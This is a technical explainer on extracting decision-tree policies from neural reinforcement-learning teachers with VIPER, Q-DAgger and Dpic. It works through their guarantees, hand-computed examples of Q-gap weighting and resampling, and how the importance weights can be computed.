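Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe, a forerunner of Q-DAgger, avoids this problem by working with the cost of each action separately. It runs the student up to a random step, tries an action there, lets the expert finish the run, and records the total cost from that step on. It then trains the student to choose actions with low recorded costs. This is more accurate than using a single weight per row, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a different cost for every action, while single weights work with standard tree software.

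### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee for Q-DAgger resembles the one for DAgger. Bastani and colleagues write ε_N for the training loss in both, although the two losses have different units, so it is clearer to use two symbols. Let ε_N keep its meaning from DAgger's bound, the lowest achievable error rate. Let w_N be the lowest average weighted error that any single permitted policy could achieve on the states from all N rounds, with each error counting as much as the Q-gap of its state (or the convex version of this). After enough rounds, with high probability, at least one of the students satisfies

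DAgger: return lost ≤ uTε_N + a constant

Q-DAgger: return lost ≤ Tw_N + a constant

The factor u is the largest loss of reward that one wrong action can cause. Foster and colleagues call it the recoverability parameter. In cart-pole, it can be nearly as large as T.

Q-DAgger's bound has no u in front, but costs have not disappeared from it, because they are now inside w_N. No Q-gap is larger than u, so on the same states w_N is at most uε_N. The two are equal if every error falls on a state with the largest possible Q-gap. The improvement therefore depends entirely on where the errors are. Take a 200-step task with a maximum return of 200, u = 200 and a student that is wrong in 1% of states, or twice per rollout on average:

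| Average Q-gap where the student is wrong | Q-DAgger's term, Tw_N | DAgger's term, uTε_N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 400 |
| 20 | 40 | 400 |
| 100 | 200 | 400 |

DAgger's term exceeds the maximum return in every row, so it puts no useful limit on how much return the student can lose. Q-DAgger's term is small when errors reduce the return only slightly, but in the last row it does not rule out the student losing the entire return.

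The proof combines the lemma with an earlier result by Ross and colleagues, who treat training as a repeated game. In each round, the learner picks a policy and incurs its average loss on the states that policy reaches. A **no-regret** learner's average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. With such a learner, the N students have an average weighted error of little more than w_N on their own states, and at least one student does as well as the average. The weighted error is never less than the exact loss, and by the lemma, the lost return is T times the average exact loss.

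As with DAgger, the theorem requires an impractical number of rounds. The number grows with ℓ²T², where ℓ is the largest possible weighted error in a single state. DAgger's guarantee for a limited number of rollouts has u² in place of ℓ². If ℓ and T are both 200, ℓ²T² is about 1.6 billion rounds, ignoring constant factors. The theorem is mainly a reason to choose this loss, and it can't be used to predict how well a tree from 80 rounds will perform.

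Q-DAgger also differs from AggreVaTe in that its w_N is never negative. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that the corresponding term in AggreVaTe's bound can be negative if some permitted policy is better than the expert on the collected states. The Q-gap counts every departure from the teacher as an error, even one that would increase the return.

### An example where the error rate is misleading

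Bastani and colleagues constructed a small task in which, of two policies, the one that agrees with the teacher more often performs much worse. The version here has T = 30 steps and a constant α = 0.5.

There are 19 states in a row, numbered −9 to 9, and the agent starts in state 0. It can move left or right. In state −8 it can also move down to a goal, which has a reward of 30. State 9, at the right end, has a reward of 30 − α = 29.5, and no other state has a reward. The run ends when the agent leaves the goal or either end of the row, or tries an unavailable action, such as moving down from any state except −8. The teacher moves left eight times and then down, for a return of 30.

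Only two students are allowed. One always moves left, and the other always moves right.

"Always left" makes ten decisions, in states 0 to −9. It disagrees with the teacher only in state −8, where it walks past the goal, and its return is 0. "Always right" also makes ten decisions, in states 0 to 9. It agrees with the teacher only in state 9, where right is the only available action, but its return is 29.5.

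The paper's appendix gives the disagreement rates as 1/30 for "always left" and 29/30 for "always right". The second figure should be 9/30, because the run ends after ten decisions and "always right" disagrees in nine of them. As shares of the decisions actually made, the rates are 10% and 90%. The argument still holds, because as the row gets longer, the rate for "always left" approaches zero and the rate for "always right" approaches one third.

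The exact losses rank the two policies correctly. "Always left" loses 30 in state −8 and nothing elsewhere. "Always right" loses nothing in states 0 to 7, because after each of those moves the teacher could still turn back and reach the goal in time. In state 8 it loses 0.5, because moving right leads to 29.5 instead of 30.

The Q-gaps, however, do not. Moving down from most states ends the run with no reward, so the lowest Q-value is 0 and the Q-gap is 30 in every state from −8 to 8. The table adds up the losses over each policy's own rollout:

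| | Always left | Always right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |
| Disagreements in ten decisions | 1 | 9 |
| Sum of exact losses | 30 | 0.5 |
| Sum of Q-gaps where it disagrees, all three actions | 30 | 270 |
| The same, counting only available actions | 30 | 0.5 |

Bastani and colleagues' theorem about this task is correct, but it concerns the exact loss. Q-DAgger trains on the Q-gap, which makes the better policy look nine times worse. Taking the minimum over only the actions available in each state, as in the last row, reduces the Q-gap to 0 in states 0 to 7 and to 0.5 in state 8, and ranks the policies correctly. The upper bound stays valid as long as the minimum includes every action the student could take.

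Whether "always right" is the better tree still depends on the tree's purpose. Of the teacher's nine decisions in its own rollout, "always left" matches eight and "always right" matches none. "Always left" is therefore a far more accurate description of the teacher, even though it earns no reward.

### VIPER line by line

VIPER applies this weighting to decision trees. Its inputs are a simulator, the teacher, the teacher's Q-values, the number of rollouts per round (M) and the number of rounds (N).

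```
1  data = empty table
2  tree[0] = the teacher
3  for i = 1 to N:
4      run tree[i-1] for M rollouts and label each state
       with the teacher's action
5      add the labelled states to data
6      sample = rows drawn at random from data, with probability
       proportional to V(s) - min Q(s, a)
7      tree[i] = CART(sample)
8  return the best of tree[1] ... tree[N] in validation
```

Lines 1 to 5 are DAgger's rounds of rollouts and relabelling. The teacher acts in the first round, and the latest tree acts in every later one. The Atari Pong settings, M = 10 and N = 80, give 800 rollouts.

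Line 6 is the new step, and it draws rows in proportion to their Q-gaps. A row with a Q-gap of 40 is ten times as likely to come up as a row with a Q-gap of 4, and a row with a Q-gap of zero never comes up. VIPER draws a new sample from the whole table in every round, so a row that it misses once can still appear later.

Drawing rows in this way has the same effect, on average, as weighting the errors. If a tree is wrong on certain rows, its expected error rate on the sample is

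(sum of the Q-gaps of the rows it gets wrong) ÷ (sum of the Q-gaps of all rows)

The denominator is the same for every tree, so the tree with the lowest expected error on the sample also has the lowest weighted error on the full table. VIPER can therefore use CART unchanged. Chance also affects which rows appear in any one sample.

The formula in line 6 has no step number. Bastani and colleagues assume that the teacher and its Q-values do not change over time, which they describe as typical in practice. This is an approximation in a task of fixed length, because a push that would topple the pole loses hundreds of steps of reward early in a run but almost none just before the end. A network that does not receive the step number as an input cannot distinguish the two cases.

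**Line 7** grows each tree from nothing and does not reuse the previous one.

Line 8 is necessary because the theorem covers only the best of the N students. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports results that contradict the VIPER paper's on whether the weights make trees smaller in practice.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem applies to Q-DAgger with a no-regret learner, which VIPER does not have. The usual way to get one is to fit the best policy to all the data so far under a convex loss, which keeps each new policy close to the last. Trees lack this stability because a few new rows of data can change the first split and everything below it. In the published NIPS 2018 reviews of the VIPER paper, one reviewer asked how VIPER's heuristics affect the theoretical result. The paper does not estimate how much of the guarantee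 is lost.

No-regret learning over trees is possible in principle. Ross and Bagnell point out that when the set of policies is finite, randomised methods such as weighted majority are no-regret. But weighted majority keeps a running score for every policy, and there are too many trees for that. With four features and 20 possible thresholds for each, there are 80 possible tests. A full tree of depth three has seven tests and eight leaves, so with two actions there are 80⁷ × 2⁸ ways to fill it in, or about 5 × 10¹⁵.

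CART's greedy search adds another gap, because it may not find the best tree within the size limit, which is the tree w_N refers to. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not optimally trade off size and performance.

The lemma also requires the teacher's true Q-values, but a network outputs only estimates. If the network overestimates every action in a state by the same amount, the error cancels in the subtraction. Otherwise, taking the minimum tends to select the action the network underestimates most. Suppose three actions all have a true Q-value of 10 and the network's estimates are 10.4, 9.8 and 9.1. The estimated Q-gap is 1.3, although the true gap is 0. This bias tends to grow with the number of actions.

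Even with perfect Q-values, the weights can steer a limited student towards situations it cannot handle, because a Q-value assumes that the teacher will act from then on. Ross and Bagnell illustrate this with a driver who can take a short, narrow road between two cliffs or a longer, safe one. The expert takes the narrow road, but every permitted student would fall off it. Suppose that, under the expert's Q-values, choosing the safe road adds a loss of 5, and every student's errors on the narrow road add a loss of 100. Once the training data include states from the narrow road, every student receives the loss of 100, whichever road it would choose. A student that picks the safe road receives a further 5 at the junction. Training therefore favours the narrow road, although a student that took the safe one would reach the goal. The lemma still holds because it sums each student's losses over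 that student's own rollouts, and a student on the safe road never reaches the narrow road's states. The fitting step instead compares all students on the same data.

The size of the tree is a more basic limit. Suppose a task has four actions, each essential in some states. A tree with three leaves can output at most three of them, so it must be wrong wherever the fourth is needed. If those states make up 2% of the table and each has a Q-gap of 100, then w_N is at least 2. Over 200 steps the bound allows a loss of 400, which is more than the whole return in 200-step cart-pole. Weights can influence which action the tree leaves out, but they cannot add a leaf. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes the general point that VIPER's trees perform poorly when a tree is a poor approximation of the teacher. Foster and colleagues' more favourable results for behaviour cloning do not resolve this problem,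 because they mostly assume that the permitted policies include the teacher's own, and a small tree can rarely reproduce a network exactly.

Weighting also helps most in this situation, because a student that can't avoid errors can at least make ones that do little harm. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) gives the example of financial trading. Most of the time, buying or not buying an asset makes little difference to profit, but at a few moments the price moves sharply, and a simple policy should match the expert then. The paper's method trains simple policies, such as linear ones, on a fixed set of the expert's rollouts, and its loss includes the expert's estimate of how much better or worse each action is.

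When the states come from the expert's rollouts, the lemma no longer gives the lost return exactly. Dispoto and colleagues use a bound that subtracts a penalty for the difference between the student's and expert's policies, multiplied by γ/(2(1 − γ)³), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 495,000, so the bound is informative only if the student is almost identical to the expert. VIPER avoids this penalty by collecting the student's own rollouts.

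The weighted error of a fitted tree on the full table shows whether the theorem could help. This error is the tree's average Q-gap per row, counting correct rows as zero, and it is an upper estimate of w_N for that table. If the error times T is close to the teacher's return, the theorem provides no assurance about the tree. The error may be large because of the size limit, a missing feature or a poor greedy split. Refitting with a larger limit shows whether size is the problem.

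## A worked example: how weights and samples change the tree

This invented example is small enough to work through by hand. A teacher's rollouts have produced ten records. Each state has two binary features, x and y, and the teacher goes either left or right. With only two actions, the Q-gap equals the value lost by taking the wrong one.

| x | y | Records | Teacher's action | Q-gap of each record | Total Q-gap |
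| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | left | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | right | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | 1 | 1 |
| | | **10** | | | **29** |

The teacher goes left only when both features are 0. A tree needs two tests to express that rule. Suppose the size limit allows only one test, so the tree gives the wrong action in at least one state.

### One split, with and without weights

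CART compares the two possible splits by the average Gini impurity of the groups they create. With two actions, a group's impurity is 2 × (share of left) × (share of right). In the weighted rows below, each record's weight is its Q-gap.

| | Split on x | Split on y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Unweighted** | | |
| Feature is 0 | 5 left, 1 right: 2 × 5/6 × 1/6 = 0.278 | 5 left, 3 right: 2 × 5/8 × 3/8 = 0.469 |
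| Feature is 1 | 4 right: 0 | 2 right: 0 |
| Average | 6/10 × 0.278 = **0.167** | 8/10 × 0.469 = 0.375 |
| **Weighted** | | |
| Feature is 0 | 5 left, 20 right: 2 × 5/25 × 20/25 = 0.32 | 5 left, 3 right: 0.469 |
| Feature is 1 | 4 right: 0 | 21 right: 0 |
| Average | 25/29 × 0.32 = 0.276 | 8/29 × 0.469 = **0.129** |

CART splits on x without weights and on y with them. The next table compares these two trees with a third that ignores both features and always goes right.

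| Tree | Records where it matches the teacher | Cost of its errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left if x = 0, otherwise right | 9 of 10 | 20 |
| Left if y = 0, otherwise right | 7 of 10 | 3 |
| Always right | 5 of 10 | 5 |

The unweighted tree makes one error, on the critical record. The weighted tree gets that record right but makes three less serious errors at (1, 0). If the tree is going to replace the teacher, the weighted one looks better. The unweighted tree better describes what the teacher does in its own rollouts, with a fidelity of 90% against 70%.

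How large does the critical Q-gap have to be before the split changes? Each split leaves one mixed group, which contains the "left" records (total weight 5) and some "right" records. For the split on x, the "right" weight in that group is the critical Q-gap, c. For the split on y, it is 3. Leaving out the division by the total weight, which is the same for both splits, the impurities are

split on x: 2 × 5 × c / (5 + c)

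split on y: 2 × 5 × 3 / (5 + 3)

The first expression grows with c and equals the second when c = 3. CART therefore splits on y whenever the critical Q-gap is above 3, which is also the point at which one critical error loses more value than three minor ones. A rough estimate of the Q-gap would be enough here, since gaps of 4 and 20 lead to the same split. The two thresholds match partly by luck, because CART minimises impurity rather than the total loss of the finished tree.

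### Drawing a sample instead

VIPER samples records in proportion to their Q-gaps instead of giving CART the weights. Suppose it draws ten rows from this table, with repeats allowed. Each draw has a 20/29 chance of picking the critical record, so that record appears 6.9 times on average, and the sample will almost certainly include it at least once.

The "left" records are in more danger. Together they have a probability of 5/29 per draw, so the chance that none of them appears is

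(24/29)¹⁰ ≈ 0.15

In about 15% of samples, every row is labeled "right", so CART produces a tree that always goes right. In about another 12%, the sample has at least one "left" row, but rows from (1, 0) outnumber the "left" rows, so the majority label in the y = 0 group is "right" and the tree again always goes right.

Sometimes the two actions are equally common in a leaf. According to scikit-learn's *DecisionTreeClassifier* documentation, a tied leaf takes the action that comes first in the list of classes, which is "left" if the actions are stored by name. With that rule, about 73% of ten-row samples produce the same tree as direct weighting.

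The equivalence between resampling and weighting that Bastani and colleagues rely on holds only on average, for any one fixed tree. CART can still grow different trees from different samples, as it does 27% of the time here. The damage is limited in this example because always going right has a loss of 5, compared with 3 for the intended tree and 20 for the unweighted one. Sampling by Q-gap tends to leave out records with small Q-gaps, where mistakes do the least harm.

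A larger sample reduces the noise. VIPER's pseudocode does not specify the sample size, so one could draw 100 rows from the ten records. The chance of missing every "left" record is then negligible, but rows from (1, 0) still outnumber the "left" rows in about 8% of samples. With 1,000 rows, this almost never happens.

Behrouz, Lécuyer and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Optimization of Weighted Sparse Decision Trees*, give a bound on this kind of sampling error. The printed formula has the sample size in the denominator, which would make larger samples less reliable. The standard result for averages, Hoeffding's inequality, has it in the numerator. For a tree chosen before the sample of S rows is drawn,

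chance that the sampled error rate is off by ε or more ≤ 2 exp(−2Sε²)

The intended tree has a weighted error rate of 3/29, and the tree that always goes right has 5/29. By the bound, about 1,550 rows are enough to keep one tree's sampled error within 1/29 of its true value 95% of the time. That number is cautious for this example, but it is a rough guide to how many rows it takes to tell two similar trees apart.

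Real tables have thousands of rows, so the noise usually doesn't change the first few splits. It matters more near the bottom of a large tree, where a split may depend on a handful of rows.

### Giving CART the weights directly

A simple way to avoid the noise is to pass the Q-gaps to scikit-learn's fitting function as the weight for each record. The function then uses sums of weights instead of counts to compute how much a split reduces impurity, which gives exactly the weighted calculation above every time.

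With whole-number weights, one can also copy each record as many times as its Q-gap. This turns the ten records into 29 rows, and CART finds the same splits. Fractional weights need rounding first, and the table becomes unwieldy when the largest weight is many times the smallest.

Behrouz and colleagues compared all three options (direct weights, copying and sampling) on seven datasets with between 723 and 20,000 records. Sampling was the fastest and the least accurate, which they attribute to its using only part of the data. Copying was faster than direct weights and lost little accuracy. But their software searches for optimal trees using fast operations on single bits, and real-valued weights slowed it down by a factor of about 100. CART, which VIPER uses, does not have this slowdown, so their main reason for sampling does not apply to VIPER.

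*Misaligned by Design* (2025) lists similar drawbacks of resampling: it leaves out some records, repeats others and adds randomness. The paper also notes that drawing the same record repeatedly can express more complicated preferences between errors than a single weight can. VIPER has only one weight per record, so it doesn't benefit from this.

*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) found that resampling did better than reweighting in classification, regression and a reinforcement learning task. This is because those models learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model in many small steps, each based on a few records. A record with a weight of 20 causes one very large step, while 20 copies spread over the training run cause 20 ordinary ones. CART looks at all the records at once when it chooses a split, so this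 is no reason to resample for a tree.

Switching from resampling to direct weights can still change the tree if each leaf must contain a minimum number of records, which is a common limit. Suppose the minimum is three. With direct weights, only two records have y = 1, so CART cannot split on y, however much those records weigh. It splits on x instead. The x = 0 leaf then has a weight of 20 for "right" and 5 for "left", so both leaves choose "right". In a resample of 100 rows, about 72 have y = 1, so CART can split on y.

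The better behaviour depends on the minimum's purpose. If it is meant to stop the tree from relying on too few observations, resampling defeats it, because 69 copies of one record count as 69 observations. If it is only meant to keep the tree small, scikit-learn has a second setting that requires each leaf to hold a minimum share of the total weight. The y = 1 leaf holds 72% of the weight, so it easily meets this requirement.

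### A second round

In VIPER's second round, the weighted tree acts, going left whenever y = 0. Suppose that in one rollout it visits only state (1, 0) and makes six errors there. Each error loses 1, so the tree's return is 6 below the teacher's. The teacher labels the six new records "right", and they are added to the table, which now has nine records at (1, 0) and a total weight of 35.

| | Split on x | Split on y |
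| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature is 0 | 5 left, 20 right: 0.32 | 5 left, 9 right: 0.459 |
| Feature is 1 | 10 right: 0 | 21 right: 0 |
| Average | 25/35 × 0.32 = 0.229 | 14/35 × 0.459 = **0.184** |

CART still splits on y, but the majority in the y = 0 leaf has changed from "left" to "right". The new tree therefore always goes right, and the test on y has no effect. Anyone reading the tree should merge the two leaves first, to avoid concluding that y matters.

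The second tree does better than the first on the table of 16 records, where it loses 5 and the first tree loses 9. In its own rollouts, it loses 1 each time it reaches (0, 0), but the table doesn't show how often that will happen because all five (0, 0) records came from the teacher. If the new tree reaches (0, 0) twice per rollout, it loses 2 and is an improvement, but at eight times per rollout it loses 8 and is worse than the first tree.

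Suppose it is eight. Round three adds eight "left" records, so the y = 0 leaf now holds 13 "left" records and 9 "right". The leaf switches back to "left", and the third tree is the same as the first. The procedure can keep alternating, because a tree with one split cannot be right at all three of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and running each tree adds records from the states where it is wrong. Stopping after two rounds and keeping the last tree would give the worse of the two.

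DAgger's guarantee is no reason to prefer the last policy either. Ross and colleagues note that it holds equally well for a policy picked at random from the sequence. VIPER's final comparison should use new rollouts of each tree, because the wrong tree would have scored better on the table from round two.

### Two splits

Suppose the size limit allows two splits on the original ten records. The unweighted tree tests x first. All the records with x = 1 are "right", so it uses its second test to separate (0, 0) from (0, 1). The weighted tree tests y first and then separates (0, 0) from (1, 0).

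```
Unweighted                     Weighted
x = 1?                         y = 1?
    yes: right                     yes: right
    no:  y = 1?                    no:  x = 1?
             yes: right                     yes: right
             no:  left                      no:  left
```

Both trees match the teacher on every record and go left only at (0, 0), so they represent the same policy. They also have the same number of nodes. In this example, weighting improves the policy only when the size limit forces the tree to make errors. Weighting still changes the order of the tests, so a reader who assumes the top test is the most important would interpret the two trees differently.

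Even here, resampling can produce the wrong policy. About 34% of ten-row samples contain no records at (1, 0). CART can then separate the sample perfectly with one split on y, so it never uses the second split, and the tree goes left at (1, 0). Samples with no "left" record also fail, so only about 55% of ten-row samples produce the correct policy, while direct weights always produce it.

Extra splits also cannot help if the tree lacks a feature that the teacher uses. Suppose the tree can test x but not y. It then cannot separate the records at (0, 0) from those at (0, 1), however many splits it has. Without weights, the x = 0 leaf goes left, by five records to one, and loses 20 on the critical record. With weights, it goes right, by 20 to 5, and loses 5. Weights can therefore matter even without a size limit, and if weighting changes the policy of a very large tree, a missing feature is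 one possible cause.

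## Where the weights come from and whether they help

To compute a Q-gap, VIPER needs a Q-value for every action in every collected state. Some teachers don't output these values, so researchers have tried several substitutes. Some of these measure something quite different from how much reward depends on the choice of action.

### Teachers that output Q-values

With a deep Q-network, the Q-gap is the largest output minus the smallest. If a cart-pole network outputs 62 for "left" and 41 for "right", the state has a weight of 21.

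A network can choose the right action even when its Q-values are badly wrong, because its choice depends only on which value is largest. If the true Q-values are 400 and 3 and the network outputs 52 and 50, it takes the right action, but the weight is 2 instead of 397, an error that can't be detected from the teacher's return.

Poor training can affect the labels as well. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* presents INTERPRETER, a method that extracts trees and converts them into short Python programs. For classic control tasks, some of its teachers were ready-made deep Q-networks that had not converged. Extraction from these networks was noisy, and the trees performed poorly. Wrong weights may have contributed, but an undertrained network also chooses bad actions, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

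### Log probabilities as a substitute

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, trains one network to output action probabilities and another to estimate V(s). Neither outputs Q-values. For such teachers, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability instead:

Q(s, a) = log π*(a | s)

The justification comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The best policy for that combined objective chooses each action with probability

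π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), summing over all actions b

Taking logarithms gives

log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − log Σ exp(Q(s, b))

The last term is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when we subtract one action's value from another's. The Q-gap is then the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest action probabilities. Changing the bonus for randomness multiplies every weight by the same constant, which doesn't affect the tree.

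| Probabilities of two actions | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.9999 and 0.0001 | 9.2 |

These weights equal true Q-gaps, up to a constant, only if the teacher has reached the optimum of the maximum-entropy objective, which ordinary policy-gradient training does not optimize. As long as one action is even slightly better than the other, further updates tend to raise its probability. The final ratio of the two probabilities therefore depends on how much the network has trained on similar states, as well as on the difference in reward between the actions.

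Suppose a cart-pole teacher pushes left with probability 0.99 when the pole is upright, although it could recover from either push. The weight is 4.6, but the true Q-gap is close to zero. In a rarely visited state near the edge of the track, the teacher gives the two pushes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the wrong push reduces the return by 397. The weight there is 0.4, so VIPER draws the upright state about eleven times as often as the state near the edge.

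Actions with the same effect cause a similar problem. Atari Pong has two actions that both move the paddle up. If the network gives one of them a probability of 0.97 and the other 0.001, the weight is at least 6.9, even in a state where the paddle's movement doesn't matter.

Action probabilities still carry some information as a substitute for Q-gaps. A network usually learns early to avoid an action that ends the run immediately, so large Q-gaps and extreme probabilities will often occur together. They are most likely to differ in rare states, where the weights also matter most for the tree.

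Bastani and colleagues used log probabilities in place of Q-values for their policy-gradient teachers on the simplified Pong game and on cart-pole. The Atari Pong teacher was a deep Q-network, which provides its own Q-values. For another cart-pole tree, they used a linear-quadratic regulator (a controller computed from the equations of motion) as the teacher and set Q(s, a) to minus the controller's predicted future cost from s. As printed, this formula gives every action in a state the same value, so every Q-gap would be zero. The paper does not explain how the formula led to usable weights.

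Anyone with a simulator can avoid log probabilities by trying each action for one step and adding the reward to V(s′) from the PPO teacher's value network. This requires an accurate value network, which a good policy does not guarantee. Garrido-Merchán found that on cart-pole, value networks explained little of the variation in returns for teachers that solved the task quickly, because nearly every state those teachers visited had the same value.

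Alternatively, one can measure the losses by trying each action in a state and letting the teacher finish the run. Doing this for 100,000 cart-pole states, with two actions and up to 500 steps per run, could take 100 million steps, but a few hundred states are enough for a check. If ranking those states by measured loss gives a very different order from ranking them by weight, the weights are unlikely to help.

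### Other formulas for a state's weight

VIPER computes its weights as the teacher's own value minus the lowest Q-value. INTERPRETER's published algorithm replaces the teacher's own value with the mean Q-value. Garrido-Merchán, whose teachers were PPO networks, uses the difference between the two highest logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

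The table applies each idea to states with three actions, using Q-values throughout for comparison:

| Q-values | Highest minus lowest | Mean minus lowest | Highest minus second-highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 9.9, 0 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| 10, 5, 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 3.3 | 10 |

With two actions, all three formulas produce the same tree, because the mean Q-value minus the lowest is half the Q-gap. Cart-pole has two actions, so its logit margin is identical to Bastani and colleagues' log-probability weight.

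With more actions, the mean can reverse the order of importance. Both wrong actions in the last row lose 10, yet that state gets half the weight of the one in the first row, where one of the wrong actions is almost harmless. The effect grows with the number of actions. In an Atari game with 18 actions, the mean minus the lowest value is 0.56 if one action is worth 10 and the rest are worth nothing. It is 9.4 if 17 actions are worth 10 and one is worth nothing, so the state where almost any action will do gets 17 times as much weight.

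The margin between the top two actions is a more sensible weight if the tree usually confuses the teacher's action with the next best one. But this margin is not an upper bound on the loss, so Q-DAgger's guarantee does not cover it. In the first row, if the tree takes the third action, the loss is 100 times the weight.

### A cost for every action

No single number per state can describe a choice among three actions. Take two states from different parts of a task:

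| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Q-gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-values in state A | 10 | 9.9 | 0 | 10 |
| Q-values in state B | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The teacher takes action 1 in state A and action 2 in state B. Suppose the size limit forces both states into one leaf. VIPER weights A at 10 and B at 5, so the leaf takes action 1 and loses 5 in B. Action 2 would have lost only 0.1, in A. VIPER makes the wrong choice because it weights the small error of taking action 2 in A as heavily as the large error of taking action 3 there.

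*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* removes this flaw with a method called Dpic, which puts the cost of each action into the tree-growing algorithm itself. For a group of states D, the cost of labelling the whole group with action a is

C(a) = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)], summing over states s in D

A leaf takes the action with the lowest cost. In the example, the three actions have costs of 5, 0.1 and 15, so the leaf takes action 2. The term in brackets is the exact loss from Q-DAgger's theory, before the Q-gap replaces it.

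Choosing splits is harder. It would seem natural to pick the split that most reduces the total cost of the leaves' actions, but many splits leave both new groups with the same best action as before. All of those splits reduce the cost by zero, so the algorithm has no reason to prefer one over another. Dpic uses entropy instead. Let W be the sum of C(a) over all actions, and let c(a) = C(a)/W be each action's share. Then

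H = −Σ c(a) log c(a), summing over actions a

gain = H(group) − (W₁/W) H(part 1) − (W₂/W) H(part 2)

and the algorithm picks the split with the largest gain.

With two actions, the cost of "left" is the total Q-gap of the records labelled "right", and vice versa. If V(s) is the teacher's own Q-value, Dpic is then equivalent to an entropy-based tree that uses the Q-gaps as direct weights. Per-action costs can improve on that only when there are at least three actions, but entropy is then also a less reliable guide. For example, a leaf that holds only state B has costs of 5, 0 and 5, so its entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, even though its best action loses nothing.

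Dpic computes V(s) with the maximum-entropy formula, as log Σ exp(Q(s, a)). If a state has two actions, both with a Q-value of 10, this gives 10.69, so each action gets a penalty of 0.69 although neither loses any reward. This extra amount is the same for every action in a state, so it cannot change which action a leaf takes, but it can make splits harder to compare. For a policy-gradient teacher, the penalty becomes −log π(a | s). A leaf then takes the action with the highest geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities across its states, and reward no longer enters the calculation directly.

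### Why small trees need a penalty for disagreement

Dpic works offline, meaning that all its states come from the teacher's rollouts. The exact losses add up to the lost return only over the states that the tree visits. To correct for this, one would multiply each loss by how much more often the tree visits the state than the teacher does. Dpic leaves this factor out, on the grounds that a large enough tree with enough data behaves almost exactly like the teacher. A small tree does not, so a second version adds a fixed penalty α for any departure from the teacher:

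C(a) = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a) + α × (1 if a is not the teacher's action, otherwise 0)]

The penalty matters most in states where every action seems harmless. When the pole is upright, a cart-pole teacher can recover from one wrong push, so the penalty there is almost zero and a small tree may not fit these states at all. But the teacher never takes over from the tree, which will push wrongly again on the next step.

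The cart-pole results fit this explanation. With a size limit of three nodes, plain Dpic had an average return of 17.8 out of 200, while behaviour cloning and the version with the penalty both had 175.7. With 31 nodes, plain Dpic reached 199.2. (The limits appear to count internal nodes only, since a tree without a test could not do as well as the "one-node" trees did.)

The experiments covered cart-pole, mountain car (a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley) and Acrobot (a two-link arm has to swing upwards). Each task had six size limits, from 1 to 63 nodes, and each setting had ten datasets. Some version of Dpic had the highest return in 15 of the 18 settings, but this counts the best of four versions against three other methods. For the versions with a penalty, the experimenters also chose α from five values by looking at the returns.

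Comparing each version with behaviour cloning is more informative. These counts come from the published average returns:

| Method | Better than cloning | Equal | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VIPER's resampling, teacher's states only | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Dpic | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Dpic with resampling | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Dpic with penalty | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Dpic with penalty and resampling | 12 | 0 | 6 |

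Resampling by Q-gap made trees worse than plain cloning more often than it made them better, even though the teachers were trained with a Q-learning method. Many of the differences are small, however, and the published table gives no spread across datasets. When all the data come from the teacher, a tree may need to be accurate in ordinary states to stay on the teacher's path, and resampling leaves fewer records of those states. Combining Dpic with resampling counts each state's importance twice, once in the costs and once in the sampling. At 15 nodes on Acrobot, this lowered the return from −83.0 to −140.4.

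The same experiments tested regression trees that predict the teacher's Q-values and take the action with the highest prediction. These failed on all three tasks, with a return of at most 26.4 on cart-pole and the lowest possible return on the other two. Q-values vary much more between states than between actions in one state, so a small tree can predict them fairly well and still get the order of the actions wrong.

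### Per-action costs in Pong

Pong is a better test of per-action costs because the paddle has three actions: up, down and stay. The Dpic experiment used the seven-feature version of Atari Pong and the teacher from the VIPER paper, with every tree limited to a size of 80. It compared standard VIPER, which collects states from its own trees, with two offline methods, offline VIPER and Dpic. Offline VIPER had a return of −7.6, on a scale from −21 to 21. Dpic did about as well as standard VIPER, which matched the teacher's 21.0.

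The experimenters also compared the states each tree visited with those the teacher visited, using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. The discrepancy was 0.087 for Dpic and 0.345 for standard VIPER. Offline VIPER had a low return, but its discrepancy was about as small as Dpic's.

Standard VIPER's tree therefore won its games by visiting different states from the teacher, which makes it a less convincing description of the network. Dpic's tree earned a high return while visiting states like the teacher's, and Dpic never had to run a tree to collect data. The result comes from three random seeds on one game, and similar states do not prove that the tree and the network choose the same actions in them.

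Costs can also change what a reader learns from a tree. In a commercial fighting game with about 200 features, the paper compared the features that mattered most to each tree when it attacked. For the cost-based tree, these were mainly the stages of a combination attack, while for the cloned tree they were more basic quantities such as the distance to the opponent. The cost-based tree with a penalty scored 195.2 and the cloned tree 187.7, with standard deviations of 12 and 19, so the scores do not clearly separate them. The reward plausibly depends on the combination stages, but nobody checked these features against the network's own calculations. A tree that emphasises high-cost decisions could mislead readers about what the network responds to most of the time.

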